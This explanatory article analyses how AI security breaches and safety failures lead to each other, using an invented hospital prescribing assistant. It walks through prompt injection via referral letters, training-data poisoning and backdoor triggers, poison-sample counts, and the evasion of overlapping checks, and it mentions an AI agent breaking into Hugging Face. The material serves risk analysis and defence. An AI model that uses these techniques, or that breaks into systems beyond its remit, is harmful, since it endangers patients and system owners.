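# How security breaches cause safety failures in AI systems, and how safety failures open security vulnerabilities

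## What safety and security mean, and how one failure leads to the other

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm. AI security is concerned with keeping attackers from subverting those systems or stealing from them. Separate research communities built the two fields with different methods, and they still disagree about where each one ends. But a failure in one can cause a failure in the other. An attacker who breaks into a system can make it dangerous, and a badly trained system can be easy to break into or can break into other systems itself.

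A *safety failure* is harm, or behaviour that risks harm, that the system's builders and operators did not intend. A *security breach* is the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data through unauthorised action. These three terms come from ordinary computer security, and Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give AI examples of each:

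- Confidentiality means that information stays with the people entitled to it. An attacker breaks it by querying a chatbot until it reproduces private text from its training data word for word.
- Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its data without permission. Someone who slips doctored examples into the training data breaks it.
- Availability means that the system works when its rightful users need it. Attackers can break it with "sponge examples", inputs that use up as much computing time and energy as possible.

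A single event can be both a safety failure and a security breach, and many of the important ones are.

### From training data to an agent

Most current AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than by hand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes the stages of this process. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images or other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model through billions or trillions of these examples and adjusts the weights when the model gets one wrong. A language model usually has to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model",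 which can continue almost any text, including text its developers do not want it to produce.

In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, and penalises others. A chatbot's habit of refusing dangerous requests comes largely from this stage. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency that can fail, stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do.

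A safeguard is any measure against harmful behaviour. Developers train some safeguards into the model and add others outside it, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. An AI system is the model together with its filters, interface and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5.

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools. Software known as scaffolding passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser, command line or email account, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". A person can ignore a mistake in a chatbot's text, but an agent might mistakenly delete a file or complete a payment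 before anyone has looked.

### Two ways to draw the line

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) sort risks by intent. They define AI safety as "the property of an AI system to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", even where its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as remaining "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". They say an attack involves an asset of value, an adversary with a harmful purpose, and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can exploit. A later survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), adopts these definitions for agents.

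Their example is a message that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. To let Bob detect damage, Alice runs the message through a public formula that yields a short number, called a checksum, and sends that too. Bob runs the same formula on what arrives and compares the two numbers. If noise has changed the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. Now suppose that Eve intercepts the message and rewrites it. Because the formula is public, Eve can compute a new checksum for the forged text, and Bob's comparison succeeds. To catch Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on both the message and a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot produce a matching code. The checksum's reliability against noise was no evidence that it would stop a forger. Similarly, an AI safeguard that developers have tested only on ordinary use may fail against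 an attacker.

When safety and security are distinguished by intent, the same rule can count as either. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of a shop that requires approval for refunds above $50. An attacker may trick the shop's agent into breaking the rule, or the agent may break it by mistake, and the shop loses the money in both cases. The rule is a security requirement if the concern is the attack and a safety requirement if the concern is the mistake, but its wording doesn't specify which.

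Qi and colleagues define safety as protecting the outside world from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, credits Bloomfield and Rushby with a shorter version, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system.

The two schemes often agree, but they classify a hijacked car differently. Under the scheme based on intent, the whole episode is a security failure because an attacker intended it. Under the scheme based on what is protected, it starts as a security failure when the attacker takes the controls and becomes a safety failure when the car hits someone. Lin and colleagues themselves call such a crash a safety failure. That fits their own definition only if "unintended" means unintended by the people who built and run the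 car, since the attacker may have intended the crash. Qi and colleagues' scheme is more useful for tracing how harm came about because it splits an incident into stages. Intent matters more when choosing a defence because attackers, unlike noise, adapt to the defences they meet.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

That difference in adaptation has a mathematical form. Qi and colleagues describe much safety work as risk minimisation, which one can write as

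$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x$ for an input. The loss $L(\theta, x)$ grows as the model's behaviour on that input departs from what its developers wanted. The distribution $D$ describes which inputs turn up in use and how often. $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}$ means the average over inputs drawn from $D$, and $\min_{\theta}$ means choosing the weights that make the average loss as small as possible.

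Security work replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x \in A}\; L(\theta, x)$$

$A$ is the set of inputs an attacker can submit, and $\max_{x \in A}$ selects the most damaging one. The developer chooses weights that make that input as harmless as possible. $A$ depends on assumptions about the attacker's access. Someone who can only type into a chat window has a smaller set than someone who can also edit the documents a model reads.

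A system's average loss and worst-case loss can differ enormously. Suppose one input in a million makes the system fail, and score a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. The average loss is only 0.000001, but the worst-case loss is 1. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the rare input can trigger the failure every time.

Safety training for chatbots has mostly followed the first formula. Developers collect requests the model should refuse, then fine-tune it until it rarely complies. This lowers the loss on those requests and similar ones. But someone writing a jailbreak, an input that gets around a chatbot's safeguards, looks for a request unlike the ones developers collected. Adversarial training is closer to the second formula. Developers search for altered inputs that fool the current model and train it on those.

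The formulas also require different evidence. Testers can estimate an average from a good sample. They cannot compute the maximum for a large language model, because there are too many possible inputs, so they attack the model and record the worst result they find. The true maximum may be higher. A claim of security therefore remains unproven even after a hundred failed attacks, and one successful attack is enough to discredit it. A safeguard that has been beaten can still be useful. Qi and colleagues observe that alignment training, which fits a model's behaviour to human values and intentions, reduces accidental harm even though jailbreaks defeat it, and they recommend judging it separately against accidents and against attackers.

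### From one failure to the other

It is easier to picture a security breach causing a safety failure than the reverse. For example, an attacker takes remote control of a self-driving car, and the car crashes. The engineers may have made no mistake about braking distances or pedestrians, but they designed their safety measures assuming that the car's own software would give the commands, and the breach made that assumption false.

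A safety fault can also create a security vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit a fault that nobody planted. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that is too compliant. If training has left a model inclined to follow any instruction it reads, an attacker can put an instruction in a document, and the model may reveal confidential information when it reads it. The excessive compliance was already a safety fault before the attack, and it might have caused accidents without an attacker.

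Neither step is automatic. For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen (2024) searched six public databases in November 2023 for real incidents in which someone had deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Six incidents met all their conditions. Another 27 met them in part, and most of those were demonstrations by people with no malicious purpose. They expected to have missed some cases because the databases recorded vulnerabilities poorly. The search also predates the sharp rise in the use of agents in 2025, so the small total is a poor guide to how often breaches cause harm now. But the total does support the narrower point that a weakness can exist for a long time without hurting anyone.

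### Two hard cases

Suppose someone jailbreaks a chatbot and asks how to build a bomb, but the answer is too vague and impractical to use. Qi and colleagues argue that security still failed, even though the attack caused little harm outside the system. In their view, the guardrail is a property of the system that deserves protection for its own sake, and the attacker broke its integrity. They are responding to critics of jailbreak research, who have cited such answers as a reason not to worry. They add that the same vulnerability will matter more as models improve.

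That second argument has become stronger since 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, several developers now report that their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and people can consistently get round the safeguards against it. If a jailbreak gets only a useless answer from today's model, that is weak evidence that it would get a useless answer from next year's.

Tuovinen and Halunen set out, without fully endorsing it, the more basic objection that a jailbreaker has broken nothing, because a general-purpose tool can by its nature be misused and its safeguards are only arbitrary limits on what it does. But the operator decides what counts as authorised use, so getting round the operator's prohibition is unauthorised whatever one thinks of the rule. Intent is harder to judge, because some people feed hostile inputs to a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement.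 Qi and colleagues accept that these cases fall in a grey area.

The second case is an agent that breaks into a computer system nobody told it to attack. This has already happened in the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the intruder was an AI system. Using intent to separate safety from security works badly here, because the break-in may involve none of the adversaries that Lin and colleagues list (hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders). *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) limits security to malicious actors "other than the model itself". Under that definition, the break-in is purely a safety failure, although the computer's owner would also consider it a security breach.

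The scheme of Qi and colleagues gives a better answer, provided we specify whose system we mean. For the agent's developer, this is a safety failure because the developer's system has harmed the outside world, while for the computer's owner it is a security breach because something outside has harmed the owner's system. The owner need not settle whether a model can intend anything. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites a standard account from computer security in which a policy divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach, regardless of motive.

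Singhal also argues that whether an agent has "gone rogue" depends on rules that people set, so the same act may be permitted under another policy. Break-ins are a clear example, since companies pay testers to attempt them. An investigator therefore has to establish both what the agent did and what it was permitted to do.

### Whether one field contains the other

Several authors treat security as part of safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) uses safety as the umbrella term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) counts as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on resistance to attack, bias and privacy. They argue that a narrower definition would lead researchers to judge efforts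 against harm by arbitrary boundaries rather than on their merits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines safety to cover both malicious misuse and malfunction, and reserves the term security for resilience to technical interference.

Others place safety within security or separate the two. Qi and colleagues cite a definition from the security community that makes AI safety part of AI security. Singhal argues that what the leading developers call safety is really security, because their safety frameworks enforce boundaries that the developers drew themselves and do not show that the risk is acceptable to society. Lin and colleagues want safety and security to be two fields with a clear border, and Zhao wants the concepts kept separate so that engineers can study how they interact.

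Whether security is part of safety depends largely on how broadly one defines "harm". If a rival steals the confidential instructions that a company gives its chatbot, the theft may not hurt any member of the public. Ghosh and colleagues count financial loss to an organisation as harm, so for them the theft can be a safety matter. On that reading, almost any breach that causes somebody a loss is a safety matter, and security is part of safety almost by definition. If "harm" covers only harm to people and the world outside the system, much security work falls outside safety.

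The stronger, practical reason for naming both is that work done under one broad term can still neglect part of what the term covers. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on the models. They also point to medical devices. American manufacturers already worked under rules for managing safety risks, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022.

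Zhao describes how the same gap could occur in the review of a self-driving car. The developer claims to have dealt with every dangerous situation it has identified. An attacker who got past the signature check on software updates could install one that changes how the car perceives the road, and the claim would no longer hold. Reviewers who treat safety and security as one category may ask only whether the list of dangerous situations is complete, and never ask for evidence that the signature check works.

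## Mapping the routes between breach and harm in one system

A reviewer can avoid gaps like the unchecked signature by working through a system in a fixed order:

1. List the losses that matter, such as an injured patient or a leaked medical record.
2. List the system states and actions that could cause those losses.
3. List who can write to, read or copy each part of the system, including its training data, inputs, weights, tools and logs.
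4. Join each kind of access to each unsafe action, and work out whether the access could bring the action about.
5. Ask the reverse question: which faults that the builders already know about would give an outsider something to use?

We consider attackers only at the third step because a system has few losses worth listing but countless possible attackers, and because the wrong drug harms a patient whether or not anyone intended harm.

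The first two steps come from systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed for aircraft and other complex systems. The next two draw on STPA-Sec, the security version that William Young and Leveson developed, and on older diagrams called fault trees and attack trees.

The system in this section is an invented hospital assistant that reads referral letters from family doctors and drafts medicine orders. It receives 200 letters a day. For each one, it looks up the patient's record, drafts an order and sends the draft to a hospital doctor, who approves or rejects it. A supplier made the assistant by fine-tuning a base model that another company published. Every three months, the supplier fine-tunes the assistant again on recent letters and the orders that doctors approved.

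### From losses to unsafe actions

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as losing anything that a system's stakeholders value and are not willing to give up. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents by listing the people a system affects, what each of them values, and the loss that corresponds to each value. The hospital's patients value correct treatment, privacy and promptness, so the losses are harm from a wrong or missing medicine, disclosure of medical details, and delay when orders stop.

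A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. An active order that conflicts with a patient's allergies is a hazard, even though a nurse might notice it in time.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls. The assistant bases its picture on the letter and the record, while the doctor relies largely on the assistant's draft. The diagram alone reveals a weakness, because the doctor who checks the assistant also depends on it for information.

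Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. It can be missing when the system needs it, present when it does harm, badly timed, or too long or short in duration. For the command "draft an order", these give:

- The assistant drafts nothing, although the letter reports a condition that needs immediate treatment.
- It drafts penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy.
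- It drafts a dose before the result of the blood test that should determine the dose has arrived.
- It keeps renewing a medicine past the end date in the letter.

Each entry includes a context, since drafting a penicillin order is dangerous only for some patients. Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete, but that claim covers only the forms an unsafe command can take, and the analyst still has to think of the contexts. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard should catch it, because STPA is a worst-case method. The penicillin order therefore stays on the hospital's list even though a doctor has to approve it.

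### From access to unsafe actions

The last step of STPA is to explain how each unsafe action could come about, which can happen without an attack. Suppose the request for a patient's record times out and the software passes on an empty allergy list. The assistant treats the empty list as "no allergies" and drafts a prescription for penicillin.

STPA-Sec keeps the losses, the diagram and the unsafe actions, and adds deliberate causes at this point. In the handbook's version, the analyst asks whether an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or learn each command and piece of information in the diagram. An attacker who blocks the record request produces the same empty allergy list as the timeout, so the analyst has already found the dangerous part of that route by thinking about accidents.

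To ask these questions thoroughly, the analyst needs to know who has access to what. For the invented assistant, part of the answer might be:

| Part | Who can change it | Who can read or copy it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Referring doctors, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Hospital staff | The assistant follows a false statement or a hidden instruction and drafts a harmful order |
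| Patient records | Clinical staff and the records company | The same people, and the assistant | The assistant drafts an order from a false or empty allergy list |
| Fine-tuning data | The supplier, and anyone whose letters the supplier keeps | The supplier | The assistant drafts a wrong dose whenever a certain phrase appears |
| Weights | The supplier, and the publisher of the base model | The same companies, and the hosting company | A changed model drafts harmful orders, or a thief tries out letters on a copy |
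| Logs | System administrators | Administrators and the supplier's support staff | Medical details leak, or an intruder erases the evidence |

The route in the third row is the easiest to overlook. The supplier retrains on recent letters, so anyone who can send a letter can add to the training data, even a family doctor with no account on the supplier's computers.

Five parts and four unsafe actions make twenty pairs to consider, and many will have no route between them. The analyst should still record why each of those pairs has no route, because a change to the system can open one. For example, nobody can change an order through the logs if the assistant never reads them, but that protection lasts only until an engineer gives the assistant a memory of past cases.

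### Combining steps in fault trees and attack trees

Some routes need several things to go wrong together, which a fault tree shows better than a table. An engineer drawing one puts the unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. If the causes below an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply.

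In the hospital, a wrong order reaches a patient if the assistant drafts one and the doctor approves it. Say one letter in 1,000 leads to a wrong draft, and doctors approve one wrong draft in 100. The tree then gives one failure in 100,000 letters.

Fault trees are good at finding combinations of known failures, and at showing where a single failure would be enough to cause an accident. But calculating the accident's probability requires failures that happen at random with stable frequencies, and Leveson and Thomas object that software and people do not fail like that. They add that accidents can happen when no component has failed. A fault tree that includes only component failures would miss these accidents. For example, the legs of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, produced false signals when they unfolded, as engineers had expected. The requirements for the landing software did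 not mention these signals, so the software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Learned models make the difficulty worse. The figure of one wrong draft per 1,000 letters depends on both the model and the letters it receives, so a new clinic with an unusual letter format or an attacker could change it.

An attack tree has the same gates, but with an attacker's goal at the top. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) includes one for a hospital assistant similar to the invented one, with "intervene in medical procedures" at the top. The five branches leading to it are planted instructions, mishandled user sessions, errors in the software that coordinates tasks, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic. Under tampering, an AND gate joins the conditions for poisoning the training data: the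 attacker has access to the data, the operator is retraining the model, and the filtering of the data is weak. The invented hospital meets the first two by design.

Corrupted medication advice scored 4 out of 5 for both likelihood and impact. The likelihood score is for the easiest attack path, inserting instructions into text that the model reads. No clinicians or security specialists had yet checked the ratings, so they are better for ranking risks than for predicting how often attacks will succeed.

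In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), the same authors replaced these ratings with scores from a public standard for software vulnerabilities. The exploitability score $E$ is higher when an attack is easier. It depends on whether the attacker can work remotely, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a legitimate user has to do something first. The scores combine as

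$$E_{\text{OR}} = \max_i E_i \qquad\qquad E_{\text{AND}} = \min_i E_i$$

because an attacker chooses the easiest alternative, but is held up by the hardest of the steps that are all necessary. In their worked example, two ways into the system score 2.8 and 1.6, and the attack that follows scores 2.1. The better way in gives 2.8, and the whole path scores 2.1. A defence that lowered the 2.8 to 2.3 would leave the path exactly as easy as before, unless it also made the second step harder.

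Their trees showed that many different attacks pass through a few shared points, which a list of separate threats would not make obvious. For example, an assistant that accepts outside text without cleaning it is open both to hidden instructions and to false entries in its reference material.

Attack trees also miss some routes to harm. They omit the record request that times out by accident, since no attacker wants anything from it. The paper also treats data flows within a single zone of trust as secure. If the hospital's assistant summarises a letter and a second program in the same zone acts on the summary, an analyst who makes that assumption will not examine the transfer between them.

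### Putting the training process on the map

STPA covers more than either kind of tree, because it includes accidents in which no component fails and can include attackers. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons it found every scenario the older methods found, and many more, but they are assessing their own method. There is less evidence for learned systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin-dosing algorithm and a group of image generators. The steps carried over but needed adapting, because the models were opaque, their capabilities were uncertain and their outputs were complex. A language model, for example, can write almost anything, whereas an aircraft's brake controller has one command with an adjustable strength. These case studies are good evidence that people can use STPA on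 AI systems, but they did not measure how many hazards it missed.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts and found that only two modelled how the system was developed as well as how it operated. A learned model's mistake can come from how someone collected the data, trained the model or chose its architecture. An analyst who looks only at the finished system may never find that cause, though studying operation may be enough for ordinary software. Qi, Dong and colleagues propose drawing extra control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment.

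Attack analysts have made the same omission. Nagaraja and Bahsi's earlier threat model assumed nobody would retrain the hospital's model, and they added fine-tuning only in the later work. Developers who build products on other people's models may not fill the gap either. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 such developers and surveyed 86. Most were well aware of how AI could fail, but they often did not address the risk adequately when preparing a project and choosing a model. The study left out strictly safety-critical fields, so a medical supplier may be more careful.

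For the invented hospital, the supplier becomes another controller in the diagram. It issues the command "deploy the new model" based on a set of test results. The command is unsafe if the new model gives wrong doses when a certain phrase appears and none of the test letters contain that phrase. Neither the hospital's doctors nor its security staff could see this problem with the information they have.

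Explaining how unsafe actions arise is still the hardest step to do completely. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas proposes a more formal way to do it, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find what is missing. Some analysts now have a language model do part of the work, which creates another route between breach and harm. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and reports, among other hazards, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system. If the hospital uses such a tool to draw its map, the map should include the tool.

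### Asking the question in reverse

The previous steps traced paths from access to harm. The last step is to take faults the builders already know about, perhaps from complaints or test reports, and check whether an outsider could use them. A fault is useful to an attacker who can trigger it at will.

Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and discloses the private appointment in its email to colleagues. Most developers would file this accidental disclosure as a privacy bug. But a colleague who can send the user meeting invitations can exploit it by deliberately creating clashes and reading the agent's explanations to learn about the user's private appointments.

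The hospital's engineers may know that the assistant treats an empty allergy list as "no allergies", and may have given the bug a low priority because the records system rarely times out. But an attacker who can overload the records system can make it time out at any moment. If the assistant writes a drug's brand name where the hospital prefers the generic name, that is a nuisance, but an attacker could gain very little from it.

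*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) gives engineers a longer list of faults to check. It reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 kinds of technical debt in AI systems, meaning shortcuts in design or maintenance that cause trouble later. It links these to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. One kind is the "undeclared consumer", a program that uses a model's output without the builders' knowledge. If the hospital pharmacy began packing medicines from unapproved drafts, someone could prepare a drug from a harmful letter before a doctor had checked it. The review shows which links researchers have described, but not how often attackers exploit them.

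### Repeated attempts

An analyst who has found a route will want to know how much it matters, and here the most common mistake is to treat an attack as one more random failure. At 200 letters a day, the hospital handles 73,000 a year. With one natural failure in 100,000 letters, it should expect

$$\frac{73{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.73$$

failures a year, or about three every four years.

Now suppose that an attacker writes letters designed to produce a harmful order, and that 2% of them succeed. If $p$ is the chance that one letter succeeds, then $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent letters all fail. The chance of at least one success is therefore

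$$1-(1-p)^k = 1-0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

for 50 letters. Fifty ordinary letters would carry a risk of about 0.05%. An attacker could spread the 50 over a year at roughly one a week, and they would be hard to notice among 73,000 others.

The problem would barely show in the hospital's average failure rate. Fifty letters a year, each with a 2% chance of failure, add one expected failure, which raises the overall rate from one in 100,000 to about one in 42,000. That still looks excellent, even though the attacker can choose the patient and the drug.

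The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but real attempts may not be. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same letter, sending one failed letter 50 times gains the attacker nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance than the formula gives. After a first success, the 2% no longer applies, because the attacker has a letter that works and can reuse it until somebody notices.

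### Clean tests and overlapping checks

Suppose the supplier tests the assistant on 3,000 letters and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.1%. (With $n$ clean tests, the bound is close to $3/n$.)

That is weaker than it sounds, because a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 73 failures a year in this hospital. To support a claim of one failure in 100,000, the supplier would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, equivalent to four years of the hospital's letters.

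The bound also holds only for letters like those in the test. If the supplier drew its 3,000 letters from ordinary post, a crafted letter could still succeed every time. Testing on 3,000 hostile letters is better, but the bound then applies only to attackers who write as the testers did.

Suppose, finally, that the hospital adds two checks. A filter looks for suspicious text in letters, and a second model reviews the drafts. Each misses 5% of crafted letters. The chance that both miss the same letter is

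$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

where the last term is the second check's miss rate on letters that have already got past the first. If the checks are independent, that rate is still 5%, and together they miss 0.25%. If every letter that gets past the first also gets past the second, the rate is 100% and together they miss 5%, so the second check has added nothing. Over 50 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 12% in the first case and 92% in the second.

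Checks often share a weakness. Two checks might use versions of the same base model, or read text from the same scanning program and miss whatever it drops. The hospital doctor may share the weakness too, because a doctor who reads only the assistant's draft will not see what was odd about the letter. Counting three layers of defence is therefore of little use without knowing what each layer looks at and which software it depends on.

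The supplier can measure the overlap by collecting the crafted letters that get past the filter and running them through the second model. If the second model misses 40% of those, the two together miss 2% of all crafted letters, eight times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The measurement requires many letters, because a filter that stops 95% of 3,000 crafted letters leaves only about 150 for testing the second model.

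## Tracing tampered training data to unsafe behaviour

In the hospital example, anyone who could send a referral letter could also add to the data the supplier uses to retrain the assistant. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished system, and may have stopped sending letters months before a patient gets the wrong dose.

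Many poisoning attacks are meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In the hospital, the trigger might be a phrase in a letter, and the hidden behaviour might be outputting a dose ten times too high.

### Who can put material into a model

Pre-training data comes largely from the web, so anybody who can publish there can try to add to it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where people can write on pages they don't own. They estimated the chance that an attempt to comment on a random web page would put text into a training set:

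$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{filters keep the page}} \approx 0.0013$$

The first number comes from a scan of 181,857 crawled pages. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments with planted text in stored copies of pages, then ran the copies through the extraction software and filters behind an open training set called Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live sites. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,300 would have a comment section. Automated commenting software can handle that many. Adverts would not work, because the crawler doesn't save their text. Commercial developers may crawl and filter differently, so the rate for their models could be much higher or lower.

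Fewer people can write to fine-tuning data. They include contractors who write example answers, publishers of public datasets and, in the hospital's case, family doctors. When an agent browses the web to collect training examples, a hostile page can also induce it to take actions that end up in those examples.

Attackers can also tamper with training data through user feedback. The best-known case from a deployed system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it and blamed a coordinated attack. Tay is only partly a case of poisoned training, because some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated what a user typed, which involves no learning.

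Finally, someone who controls a shared model file can alter the weights directly, without tampering with the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers confirmed this with 1,025 false facts. A French news report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes a researcher who put a backdoor in a downloadable model for under $100. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

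### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

An attacker who wants a backdoor to go unnoticed needs the model to behave normally without the trigger and to misbehave with it. One can write the two aims as two terms of a single loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(\theta;\,x,\,y)\,]}_{\text{normal behaviour without the trigger}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,\ell(\theta;\,x\oplus t,\;y^{*})\,]}_{\text{chosen behaviour with the trigger}}$$

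Here $y$ is the normal answer to the input $x$, $x\oplus t$ is that input with the trigger $t$ added, and $y^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model with weights $\theta$ is likely to give the stated answer. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts.

When an attacker can only plant data, the developer's own training performs this minimisation. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. If $n$ of them are clean and $m$ are poisoned, that average is proportional to the formula above with $\lambda = m/n$. Each poisoned example changes the weights so that the trigger makes the chosen output slightly more likely. Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so few of them directly weaken its link to that output.

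Ordinary tests measure only the first term, so the supplier's test letters won't reveal the backdoor unless one of them contains the phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). The models' average accuracy over four standard benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the average for models fine-tuned without poison. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10%. They fell when the backdoor suppressed refusals and rose when it made answers hostile. An unexplained shift on TruthfulQA is a reason to look further, but an assessor needs a clean version of the same model to detect it, and may not have one.

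According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel hid a triggered payload in a neural network's weights in 2013. *BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, made such backdoors widely known. They poisoned the training data of a classifier for American road signs. The classifier still read ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The sticker had this effect only because the network had been trained on the poisoned data. The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the network for another task, where the sticker cut accuracy by 25% on average.

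Triggers have since become harder to recognise. A trigger can be a set of short strings scattered through a conversation. It can also be fine-tuning itself, so that a user who adapts a downloaded model switches on the backdoor. In one of Hughes and colleagues' attacks, the model responded negatively to any prompt about a particular public figure, so the trigger didn't depend on an unusual word that someone could search for.

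### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the training data an attacker controlled, often 0.1%. That made large models look safe, because they train on so much text that an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount to reach 0.1%.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage of training data that is poisoned matters, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio (a token is a word or part of one). The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got half or double that amount. The team scattered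 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with normal text, then had the trigger, then gibberish.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant visibly degraded writing. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that data would have to plant around 155,000 documents of the same length.

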